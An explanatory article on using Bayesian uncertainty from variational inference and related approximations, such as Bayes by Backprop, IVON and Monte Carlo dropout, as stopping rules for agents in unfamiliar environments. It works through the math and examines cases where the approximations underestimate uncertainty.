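# Bayesian uncertainty from variational inference as a trigger for agents to stop in unfamiliar environments

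## The proposal and the terms it needs

Bayesian uncertainty measures how much a machine-learning system's training data leave undecided about the current input. An ordinary neural network has one setting of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it gives one answer to each input. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over its weights. Many different settings usually fit the training data about equally well, and one can run the network with several of them and compare the answers. If the answers differ a lot, the training data did not settle the question. One proposal in robotics and AI safety is that an agent (a system that chooses actions) should stop or call for help when this disagreement gets too large.

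*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with a small remote-controlled car that has to drive through corridors without hitting anything. The car recorded 53,018 short motions while driving around one building, each consisting of a small colour image from its camera and the 16 actions that followed. From these recordings, a neural network learned to predict whether and when a given sequence of actions would end in a collision. The car is then moved to another building, where the corridors have different widths and the floors, walls and ceilings look different. The network still turns every image into a prediction, and that prediction may look just as definite as those it made in the first building.

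A Bayesian version of the network gives a hundred predictions for the same image, each from a random sample of the weights. Write $\mu$ for the mean predicted time to collision, in seconds, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the predictions. The car calls for a human whenever

$$\mu - \beta\sigma < 2,$$

where $\beta$ is a number that the designer picks. Suppose that $\beta$ is 2 and the mean prediction is four seconds. If $\sigma$ is half a second, the left side comes to 3 and the car drives on. If $\sigma$ is one and a half seconds, the left side comes to 1 and the car calls for help, although the mean prediction is the same. The single number that an agent computes from such samples and compares with a threshold is its uncertainty score, and the condition under which it halts or hands over is its stopping rule. What happens after that (standing still, a simple safe controller,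 a person taking over) is the fallback.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, Plaut considers the alternatives to having the agent stop. Training on every situation the agent could meet is impractical, and the world keeps changing after training ends. The agent can't be relied on to generalise correctly where the training data do not contain the answer. Constant human supervision gets harder as the number of systems grows, and people may be too slow to check each action in advance. A second AI system could supervise, but it may also go wrong in unfamiliar situations. The car could also learn in the new building, but McAllister and colleagues point out that this would mean letting it crash. If the agent itself recognises the unfamiliar situation and asks for help, one person can perhaps supervise many agents.

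Plaut excludes from the proposal failures that already existed in the training environment, for instance because they were rare and nobody found them. A network that has learned the wrong thing from plentiful data may be wrong with very little disagreement among its weights.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights $\mathbf{w}$ that expresses the designer's assumptions before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero, with the same width $s$ for every weight:

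$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{w};\, 0,\, s^2 I).$$

The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes if a particular setting of the weights were correct. For a training set $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ independent examples, with inputs $x_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, it is a product:

$$p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, \mathbf{w}).$$

For the car, $x_i$ is an image and a sequence of actions, and $y_i$ records the collisions that followed. A setting of the weights scores well if it gives high probability to the collisions that happened and low probability to those that did not.

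Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over the weights once the training data have come in:

$$p(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})\, p(\mathbf{w})}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the outcome $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

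$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \mathbf{w})\, p(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\mathbf{w}.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Engineers instead approximate the posterior, for instance with variational inference, which searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. They then draw samples of the weights from this approximation and use them to make the car's hundred predictions.

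### Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and calibration

More relevant data would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. Plaut's example of aleatoric uncertainty is a coin flip. For the car, it could be a closed door that somebody may or may not open as the car goes past. A thousand more recordings of that door would show how often it opens, but not whether it will open next time. An obstacle of a type that appears nowhere in the recordings creates epistemic uncertainty, which some recordings of cars driving up to it would resolve.

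The posterior predictive distribution alone does not separate these cases. The average chance of collision is about 50% whether every sampled setting of the weights gives 50%, or half give a chance near zero and the other half near 100%. Only in the second case do the predictions differ between settings, so the proposal needs the individual samples as well as their average. A single best-fitting network is not enough either. McAllister and colleagues note that such a network can represent noise in the data but not uncertainty about its own weights.

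Both kinds of uncertainty can be a reason for caution, though the sensible response differs. The agent can try to get more information before committing to a decision if that would help. Otherwise, Plaut argues, it should refer risky decisions to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk.

A network is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the car's network is calibrated, a collision follows in about 10% of the moments when it predicts a 10% chance of one. Calibration depends on the set of cases as well as the network, so a network that is calibrated in the first building may be poorly calibrated in the second.

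A stopping rule can work without calibrated confidence. Plaut describes a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. This model is miscalibrated, yet a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error. However, someone has to choose that threshold, usually from data that resemble the training data, and a threshold that separates good predictions from bad ones on those data may not do so in other environments.

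### Three departures from experience

An input is out of distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data. A new photograph from the first building is still in distribution. McAllister and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the training and test distributions hardly overlap. Their example is a driving vision system trained in cities and then used on a country road. No amount of city data would resolve its uncertainty there, but the uncertainty is still epistemic because data from country roads would reduce it.

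An environment can differ from training in three ways, and a measure that detects one of them may miss another.

An environment may be unfamiliar because its inputs look different, whether or not the difference affects what the agent should do. McAllister and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Every image is now unfamiliar, but the robot should drive exactly as before. They also tested a simulated car on traffic cones that had never appeared in its training data, and in that case the unfamiliar part of the image mattered for driving.

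The dynamics may change, meaning that the same action in the same situation has a different result. For example, if the car learned on carpet, it might slide through its turns on a waxed floor. The camera image might hardly differ from a familiar one. An uncertainty score that depends only on the image and the planned actions would then barely change, so the car would need to compare what it predicted with what happened to detect the change.

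Or the right action may change. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear work surface and now finds a vase on it. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are compatible with the training data. The robot may see the vase clearly and predict exactly how it would shatter, but still not know whether breaking it is acceptable.

Researchers have tested a version of this in the video game CoinRun. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignores it and continues to the right-hand wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies. Hardly anything in the picture has changed except the position of the small yellow coin.

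### Where the proposal comes from

The two halves of the proposal have separate histories. The first, a posterior over network weights, goes back to the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a Gaussian (bell-curve) approximation to the posterior to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Radford Neal, in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, showed that random sampling could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as one liked. The second half, a system that detects its own failures and falls back on something safer, received funding as AI safety research on 1 July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains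 Beneficial*). Percy Liang at Stanford planned to work on detecting failures while a system runs and triggering a "reasonable fallback" (Future of Life Institute, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*). The causes of failure listed there include blacked-out sensors and changes in what users want. Thomas Dietterich at Oregon State University planned to work on "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's designers had not anticipated, and to develop systems that respond to them by behaving cautiously and turning to humans for help (Future of Life Institute, *Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation*). Neither project description relies on a distribution over network weights; Dietterich planned to build on anomaly detection. The two halves appear together a year later in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*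 (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which discusses Bayesian neural networks as one way for a system to recognise that its training data do not settle a case, and to ask the user.

### Four conditions

The proposal keeps an agent safe only if four conditions hold: the approximate posterior is adequate, its uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, the rise corresponds to danger, and the agent stops in time and stopping is safe. Later sections examine each condition.

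An adequate posterior has to be close enough to the true one, and McAllister and colleagues say they cannot guarantee this for their car. It also has to include the possibilities that matter. Taylor and colleagues retell an old parable about a neural network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to measure brightness. Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier recognised types of bugs by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which varied with the day the slides were made. A Bayesian classifier could become uncertain about a Soviet tank under cloud, but only if its posterior gave some weight to the hypothesis that brightness distinguishes the tanks and some to the hypothesis that shape does.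 Taylor and colleagues think that getting the right variables into the model is quite difficult in practice.

Even a very good posterior may not produce more uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The training data rule out weight settings that fit them badly, but do not directly constrain what the remaining settings predict for an image unlike any in the data. Those predictions may disagree, which is what the proposal needs, or they may agree on a wrong answer. McAllister and colleagues argue that however well a network approximates the correct posterior, it is equipped only for inputs from the training distribution, and that its predictions on other inputs may be overconfident, incorrect or unpredictable.

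The stopping rule also has to avoid false alarms. A car that stops for every black ceiling is safe but useless, and its operators would probably switch the rule off. The score should rise when the model is unsure whether the car will collide, not just because a wall is a strange colour. In the tests by McAllister and colleagues, a rule based only on how unusual the image was did much worse than the Bayesian networks. Failing to stop when it should is more dangerous, since an agent can go wrong in a scene that looks ordinary, as the CoinRun agent does when its coin has moved.

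Finally, the stop has to prevent harm. McAllister and colleagues assumed that a call for help always prevents the crash, and they tested their rules on recorded motions, so they did not test whether a human could intervene within two seconds. Plaut gives the delay more weight and proposes that the agent act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing. Doing nothing is a good option for a small car in a corridor, but it may be the most dangerous one for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

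## How variational inference turns data into a distribution over weights

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood and the prior are easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. The denominator $p(\mathcal{D})$ is hard to compute because it is an integral over every possible setting. With one weight, ten trial values might give a decent estimate. At ten values each, two weights need a hundred combinations, and a hundred weights need $10^{100}$. The networks in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) had up to 2.4 million weights. Some simple models have an exact formula for the integral, but the layers of a neural network combine into a function that we can't integrate exactly.

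Variational inference avoids the integral by searching a family of distributions $q_\theta(\mathbf{w})$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, for the member closest to the posterior. Hinton and Van Camp proposed this for neural networks in 1993, Graves developed it in 2011, and Blundell and colleagues built on both.

### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and positive otherwise:

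$$\mathrm{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(\mathbf{w}) - \log p(\mathbf{w})\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over weights drawn from $q$. Nobody can evaluate the divergence from the posterior directly, since the posterior contains the unknown $p(\mathcal{D})$. But substituting Bayes' rule moves that unknown into a term of its own:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(\mathbf{w}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{w} \mid \mathcal{D})] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\left[\log q_\theta(\mathbf{w}) - \log p(\mathbf{w}) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})\right] + \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

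The expectation on the right, with its sign reversed, is the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\left[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})\right] - \mathrm{KL}[q_\theta(\mathbf{w}) \,\|\, p(\mathbf{w})].$$

So $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, the log of the "evidence", equals the ELBO plus the divergence from the posterior. Because the evidence does not depend on $\theta$, any change in $\theta$ that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. Everything in the ELBO can be estimated by sampling from $q_\theta$.

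The expected log-likelihood is high if networks drawn from $q_\theta$ fit the training data well. On its own it would be largest with all the probability on the single best-fitting setting, which is what ordinary training looks for. The divergence from the prior prevents this. For one weight with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a prior of width $s$ around zero, it comes to

$$\log\frac{s}{\tau} + \frac{\tau^2 + m^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

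This grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, so the spread cannot vanish. If the data carry no information about a weight, the expected log-likelihood does not depend on $m$ or $\tau$, and the best choice is $m = 0$ and $\tau = s$, which is the prior. A weight that the data constrain tightly gets a narrow distribution. The expected log-likelihood has one term per training example, while the prior counts only once, so the prior matters less as data accumulate.

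### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their training algorithm Bayes by Backprop. It stores two numbers for each weight, a mean $m$ and a number $\rho$ that sets the spread through $\tau = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is always positive. Each weight has its own bell curve, independent of the others. This independence, called the mean-field approximation, keeps storage manageable. A network with 2.4 million weights needs 4.8 million numbers, whereas storing how every pair of weights varies together would take almost three trillion.

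Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when $m$ or $\rho$ changes, and it is not obvious how to differentiate a random draw. The reparameterisation trick gets around this by drawing a number $\epsilon$ from a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) and setting

$$w = m + \tau\epsilon.$$

The randomness now sits in $\epsilon$, which does not depend on $m$ or $\tau$. Raising $m$ by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.01, and raising $\tau$ by 0.01 moves $w$ by $0.01\epsilon$. One step of training then goes as follows:

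1. Draw an $\epsilon$ for every weight and compute $w = m + \tau\epsilon$.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute the loss $f = \log q_\theta(\mathbf{w}) - \log p(\mathbf{w}) - \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \mathbf{w})$, an estimate of the negative ELBO from a single sample.
3. Use backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks, to find $\partial f/\partial w$ for every weight.
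4. Convert it into gradients for the two stored numbers:

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial m}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}.$$

5. Subtract $\alpha\Delta_m$ from $m$ and $\alpha\Delta_\rho$ from $\rho$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.

The fraction in $\Delta_\rho$ is the rate at which $w$ changes with $\rho$. If the fit gets worse whenever $\epsilon$ moves a weight away from its mean in either direction, the steps narrow that weight's spread. The term $\log q_\theta$ pushes towards a wider spread, and training settles where the two effects balance. In practice, each step uses one of $M$ small batches of the data, and the simplest correction is to multiply the prior and $q_\theta$ terms by $1/M$ in each step.

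To make a prediction, one averages the outputs of networks sampled from $q_\theta$ rather than from the true posterior. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* (Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues, 2019), the network is a robot controller that learns to imitate demonstrations, and each sampled network outputs an action. The robot carries out the mean of these actions. Their standard deviation, averaged over the dimensions of the action, measures the controller's uncertainty.

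Blundell and colleagues fitted a network to points from a wavy curve and found that its predictions spread out where there were no data, while an ordinary network confidently predicted one arbitrary continuation. When they tested the method on handwritten digits, their largest network with a plain bell-curve prior got 2.04% wrong, compared with 1.88% for ordinary training. A prior that mixed a wide bell curve with a very narrow one reduced the error to 1.32%. They chose the widths of that mixture by checking accuracy on held-out digits, so the prior partly reflected tuning and not only what they believed before seeing data.

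### An example with an exact answer

Suppose that the whole model is $y = wx$ plus noise, with a single weight. The prior on $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 0.25, and there are two observations, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. For this model the posterior is exactly a bell curve, and its precision (one divided by the variance) is the prior's precision plus a contribution from each observation:

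$$\frac{1}{\tau^2} = 1 + \frac{1^2}{0.25} + \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.$$

The posterior variance is therefore $1/21$, and the standard deviation of $w$ is about 0.22. The observation at $x = 2$ contributes four times as much as the one at $x = 1$, because the same error in the slope has twice the effect there. The observed values of $y$ affect the mean but not the variance. If they were 1 and 2, the posterior mean would be $20/21$, slightly below the slope of 1 that fits both points exactly, because the prior pulls it towards zero.

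Variational inference finds the same answer. The parts of the ELBO that depend on the spread $\tau$ are $-10\tau^2$ from the data and $\log\tau - \tau^2/2$ from the prior, and their sum is largest at $\tau^2 = 1/21$. The approximation is exact in this case because the family of bell curves contains the true posterior.

The predicted outcome is $wx$, so its epistemic standard deviation is $0.22\,|x|$. This is 0.22 at $x = 1$, where there was an observation, and 2.2 at $x = 10$, far outside the data. An agent that stopped whenever this standard deviation exceeded 1 would act at $x = 1$ and stop at $x = 10$, as it should.

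At $x = 0$, however, the standard deviation of the predictions is zero, even though there are no observations there. Every line in the model passes through the origin, so every sampled slope gives a prediction of zero. If the true line crosses the vertical axis at 3, the prediction at $x = 0$ is off by 3, but the standard deviation is still zero. This error arises because the model has no intercept. A better algorithm would not help, because the calculation is already exact.

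### What the mean-field approximation loses

With more than one weight, the approximation starts to matter. Suppose that the true posterior over two weights is a joint bell curve in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The data have said a lot about the difference between the weights and much less about their sum. A mean-field distribution has to treat them as independent, and the one with the smallest divergence from this posterior gives each weight a variance of

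$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19.$$

This is the variance that one weight would have if the other's exact value were known. For any number of weights with a Gaussian joint posterior, the optimal mean-field variance of each weight is its variance given the values of all the others.

This happens because the divergence is taken in the direction that averages over $q_\theta$, so it becomes very large if $q_\theta$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. If both weights kept a variance of 1 but varied independently, a draw with one weight at $1$ and the other at $-1$ would be ordinary. Under the true posterior, the difference between the weights has a standard deviation of 0.45, so that draw is about four and a half standard deviations from the mean. Minimising the divergence therefore shrinks both variances, which makes such draws rarer.

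If a prediction depends on the sum of the weights, its true variance is $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.9 = 3.8$, but the mean-field approximation gives $0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38$. This makes the standard deviation about 3.2 times too small. In the earlier example, McAllister's car called for help because the spread was 1.5 seconds. With an error of this size, the spread would be 0.47 seconds, the left side of the rule would be about 3, and the car would drive on.

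Raising $\beta$ to compensate does not solve the problem, because the error depends on the input. A prediction that depends on the difference between the weights has a true variance of 0.2, but the approximation gives 0.38.

Such correlations arise in even the simplest models. Add an intercept to the earlier example, so that $y = wx + b$, with variance 1 in the prior for $b$ as well. After the same two observations, the slope and the intercept have a correlation of $-0.87$, because a steeper line that starts lower passes about as close to both points. The exact and mean-field posteriors then give these standard deviations for the predicted outcome:

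| Input | Exact | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| $x = 1.5$, between the observations | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| $x = 10$ | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The mean-field version overestimates uncertainty between the two observations and underestimates it away from them, which shrinks the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a stopping rule relies on.

Blundell and colleagues note that variational methods are known to underestimate uncertainty. They worried that this would keep an agent from exploring enough in a simulated task where it had to learn by trial which mushrooms were safe to eat, but they did not observe this problem.

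### Networks that stay confident between two clusters

Results for a straight line may not hold for a neural network, where errors in the distribution over weights matter through their effect on predictions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) examined inputs that lie between two well-separated groups of training data. The car would encounter such an input if it had learned in very narrow and very wide corridors and then entered one of medium width.

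They first proved a limit for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Take two inputs $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{q}$ such that the straight line between them passes through the origin, and a point $\mathbf{r}$ on that line closer to the origin than either. If the distribution over the weights is a mean-field Gaussian, the variance of the network's output $f$ satisfies

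$$\mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{r})] \le \mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{p})] + \mathbb{V}[f(\mathbf{q})].$$

The same bound holds on line segments that cross, and are perpendicular to, a plane where one input is zero, at points closer to the plane than both ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters, it cannot exceed 0.14 at such a point between them, however far apart they are. The bound depends only on the mean-field Gaussian family, so a wider layer, a different prior or a better optimiser does not change it. Foong and colleagues proved a similar limit for Monte Carlo dropout, which samples by randomly switching off units.

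Most of the proof relies on the weights being uncorrelated. Once the first-layer weights are fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the output weights are independent, the variance of the output is a sum of terms, each a positive number times the square of one unit's output. Each term is convex in the input, so the sum is also convex: it can be flat or curve upwards, but it cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated output weights would add terms that can be negative, which could produce a hump. The rest of the variance comes from the first layer and needs a longer argument, which is why the bound is the sum of two variances rather than the larger of the two.

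This confidence would be justified if the true posterior were equally confident between the clusters, so Foong and colleagues compared the approximation with two references: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method that Neal had used, and exact inference in a Gaussian process, the model that a Bayesian neural network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. On two clusters of points in a plane, with 50 hidden units, the references agreed almost perfectly and were much more uncertain between the clusters than at the data, while the mean-field network was equally confident in both places.

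The theory is more encouraging for two or more hidden layers, where some mean-field network can match any continuous mean and variance functions arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. One unit in the last hidden layer carries the mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation, which the network multiplies by an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The theorem proves that such a distribution exists, but not that maximising the ELBO would find it. It also covers only the mean and variance at single inputs, not how the outputs at different inputs vary together.

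In experiments, maximising the ELBO did not find a distribution over weights with the right uncertainty between the clusters of data. Along the line between the clusters, the standard deviation of the mean-field networks was often about ten times smaller than that of the Gaussian process, and adding layers did not help. When a network started from weights that already showed the right uncertainty there, further training on the ELBO removed it, which suggests that the objective itself is partly responsible.

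Deeper networks can become more uncertain between clusters of data after mean-field training, but this isn't guaranteed, and papers draw different conclusions about depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) stresses the many conditions the one-layer theorem needs, and presents a network with three layers of 100 units that shows a clear increase, though a smaller one than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

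Foong and colleagues also tested the practical effect, using 11,934 measurements of naval propulsion systems. Each model started with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one about which it was most uncertain. The Gaussian process with one hidden layer reached an error of 0.04 this way, against 0.12 with random examples. The one-layer mean-field network did much worse with its own choices (0.94) than with random ones (0.15), because it skipped whole clusters near the centre of the data. An agent that used the same uncertainty score to decide when to call for help would presumably fail to call on inputs from those clusters. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had already seen the method fail on it, and they think the problem is most relevant to inputs with few dimensions. Camera images have so many dimensions that a new one may rarely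 lie between old ones.

### IVON: variational inference at the cost of ordinary training

Bayes by Backprop worked on small networks but did not scale well to large ones. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this partly to the noise that sampling adds to the gradients. The paper's alternative, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), still maximises the ELBO over independent bell curves, but its update steps closely resemble those of Adam, the optimiser that most engineers already use.

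At each step IVON draws weights $w = m + \tau\epsilon$ and computes the gradient $\hat{g}$ of the average loss per example at those weights. From this it estimates the curvature of the loss:

$$\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,\frac{w - m}{\tau^2}.$$

If the loss curves steeply upwards around $m$, the gradient is positive when $w$ lies above $m$ and negative when it lies below, so the product is positive on average. If the loss is flat, the product averages out to zero. IVON keeps running averages $\bar{g}$ of the gradient and $h$ of the curvature, with a small correction that stops $h$ from becoming too negative. Then it updates the mean and the spread:

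$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,\frac{\bar{g} + \delta m}{h + \delta}, \qquad \tau \leftarrow \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the weight decay, which acts as the prior, and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples. Adam also scales its steps by a running average, but it averages squared gradients, divides by the square root of that average, and does not sample the weights. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares the two algorithms and finds that they match line by line. Obtaining the spread takes almost no extra computation, since IVON already uses $h$ to compute the step.

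The formula gives the right variance in the one-weight example. The curvature of the loss is 4 at the first observation and 16 at the second, so the average $h$ is 10. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1, the variance is $1/(2 \times 10.5) = 1/21$. In the example with two correlated weights, IVON would also reach the mean-field answer of 0.19, because it tracks the curvature for each weight separately. The theorem about one hidden layer applies to IVON too. Shen and colleagues show an example in which IVON becomes more uncertain between clusters, but the limits of the mean-field family still apply.

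The paper describes the method's computational demands as nearly identical to those of AdamW, the common variant of Adam. This is accurate for a small image classifier, which took 0.38 hours to train with either method. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the version with 125 million parameters took 18.5 hours instead of 15.0, and the version with 355 million took 44.7 instead of 37.5. Training therefore took about a fifth longer, and memory use rose by 6% and 17%. The paper suggests that the extra sampling and unoptimised code are responsible. Using the posterior also requires more computation after training. The image experiments averaged 64 sampled networks per prediction, and an agent that did this would need 64 passes through the network for every decision.

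An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition in which the organisers compared each entry's predictions with those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised chips. The result is direct evidence on whether the approximation is adequate, but the winning entry combined five separately trained IVON models instead of using a single mean-field posterior.

Researchers have since applied IVON to larger models, mostly by starting from pretrained networks. The largest model that Shen and colleagues trained from scratch was a GPT-2 with 773 million parameters, trained on about 50 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It predicted held-out text slightly better than the AdamW version. *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) applied IVON to Llama-2, with 7 billion parameters, but only to adapters, which are small sets of added weights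 trained while the original network stays fixed. The posterior therefore leaves out uncertainty about the rest of the network. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compared IVON adapters with Bayes by Backprop adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model. When both made predictions by sampling, IVON was more accurate (80.7% against 78.4%), but Bayes by Backprop was better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 5.4 percentage points against 10.1.

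In August 2026, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, reported using IVON on two 7-billion-parameter language models. They fine-tuned the models on about two million examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They sampled weights to make the models try more varied solutions rather than to make them stop. Their best method scored slightly higher on average than standard training but took about one and a half times as long, partly because current software for this kind of training is designed for a single set of weights.

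It is also unclear what the spread means at this scale. The spread depends on $\lambda$, and *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) points out that the effective number of examples is unclear for a language model, where one could count documents or tokens. Venkatkrishna and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, using $10^9$ for one model and $10^{10}$ for the other. At $10^8$, their best method collapsed completely. A tenfold increase in $\lambda$ makes every spread about three times narrower, so a threshold on disagreement would have to change too.

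During fine-tuning, fewer than 8% of the curvature estimates moved more than a tenth away from their common starting value. Almost every weight therefore kept nearly its initial spread, which mostly reflected the designers' settings rather than the data. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning was too short. The learned spreads did matter during reinforcement learning, where replacing them with noise of the same overall size, applied equally to every weight, made the results worse than those of standard training.

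The starting value of $h$ also needs care in small networks. In an image classifier trained by Shen and colleagues, a value of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 92.7%, while 0.001 gave 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested IVON on a network with only 83 weights and 200 data points. Even with the best of 160 combinations of settings, training broke down in 14 of 20 runs, though IVON's best run fitted the training data better than the rival method did. IVON was designed for much larger networks, but small ones allow researchers to check an approximate posterior against a nearly exact one.

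## Other approximations to the posterior

Many designers who want an uncertainty score keep ordinary training instead of using mean-field variational inference. They get different versions of the network more simply, for instance by switching off units at random or by training several networks. Two slower methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Gaussian processes, mostly serve as references for checking the others.

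### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The network then gives a different prediction on each pass over the same input, and the standard deviation of these predictions can serve as the uncertainty score. A network that already uses dropout needs no retraining and no extra numbers per weight.

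The link to variational inference is that switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all the weights leading out of it to zero. For a layer with trained weight matrix $M$, each pass therefore uses

$$W = M\,\mathrm{diag}(z_1, \dots, z_d),$$

where $z_j$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. This is a random draw from a distribution over weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately maximises the ELBO for that distribution. On this reading, Monte Carlo dropout is variational inference with a different family. Training finds $M$, and the designer picks $p$.

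Gal and Ghahramani gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1 and ran a digit classifier on it a hundred times per position. At the intermediate angles the classifier's most likely answer was 5, but the probability it gave to that answer varied widely between passes. They suggest that the model should then ask a person for the label. They also had networks extrapolate a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the data, the predictions were wrong with or without dropout. The spread between passes grew there with ReLU units, which would have given a warning, but stayed bounded with units whose output saturates.

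The dispute is about whether this spread reflects what the data leave undecided. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the dropout distribution stays the same if every training example appears twice, or a thousand times. They worked out a simple case in which $d$ units together estimate an average. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimate,

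$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With 100 units and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 10% of the estimate whether there were ten observations or ten million. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation reduces the penalty on large weights as data accumulate, but in this case that changes $\mu$ and not the ratio of the standard deviation to the estimate. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the dropout rate from the data. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation but note that it gives no guarantee about the remaining error.

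Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object that the dropout distribution covers only isolated points. A model with ten weights, each kept or dropped, has only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. In their example none of these was the true one, so the true model had a probability of zero. They think dropout is more accurately described as changing the prior to favour networks with many zero weights, then finding a single best $M$ instead of a distribution over it. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) also points out that the divergence between a distribution on isolated points and a continuous posterior is not finite, so the standard variational objective is undefined.

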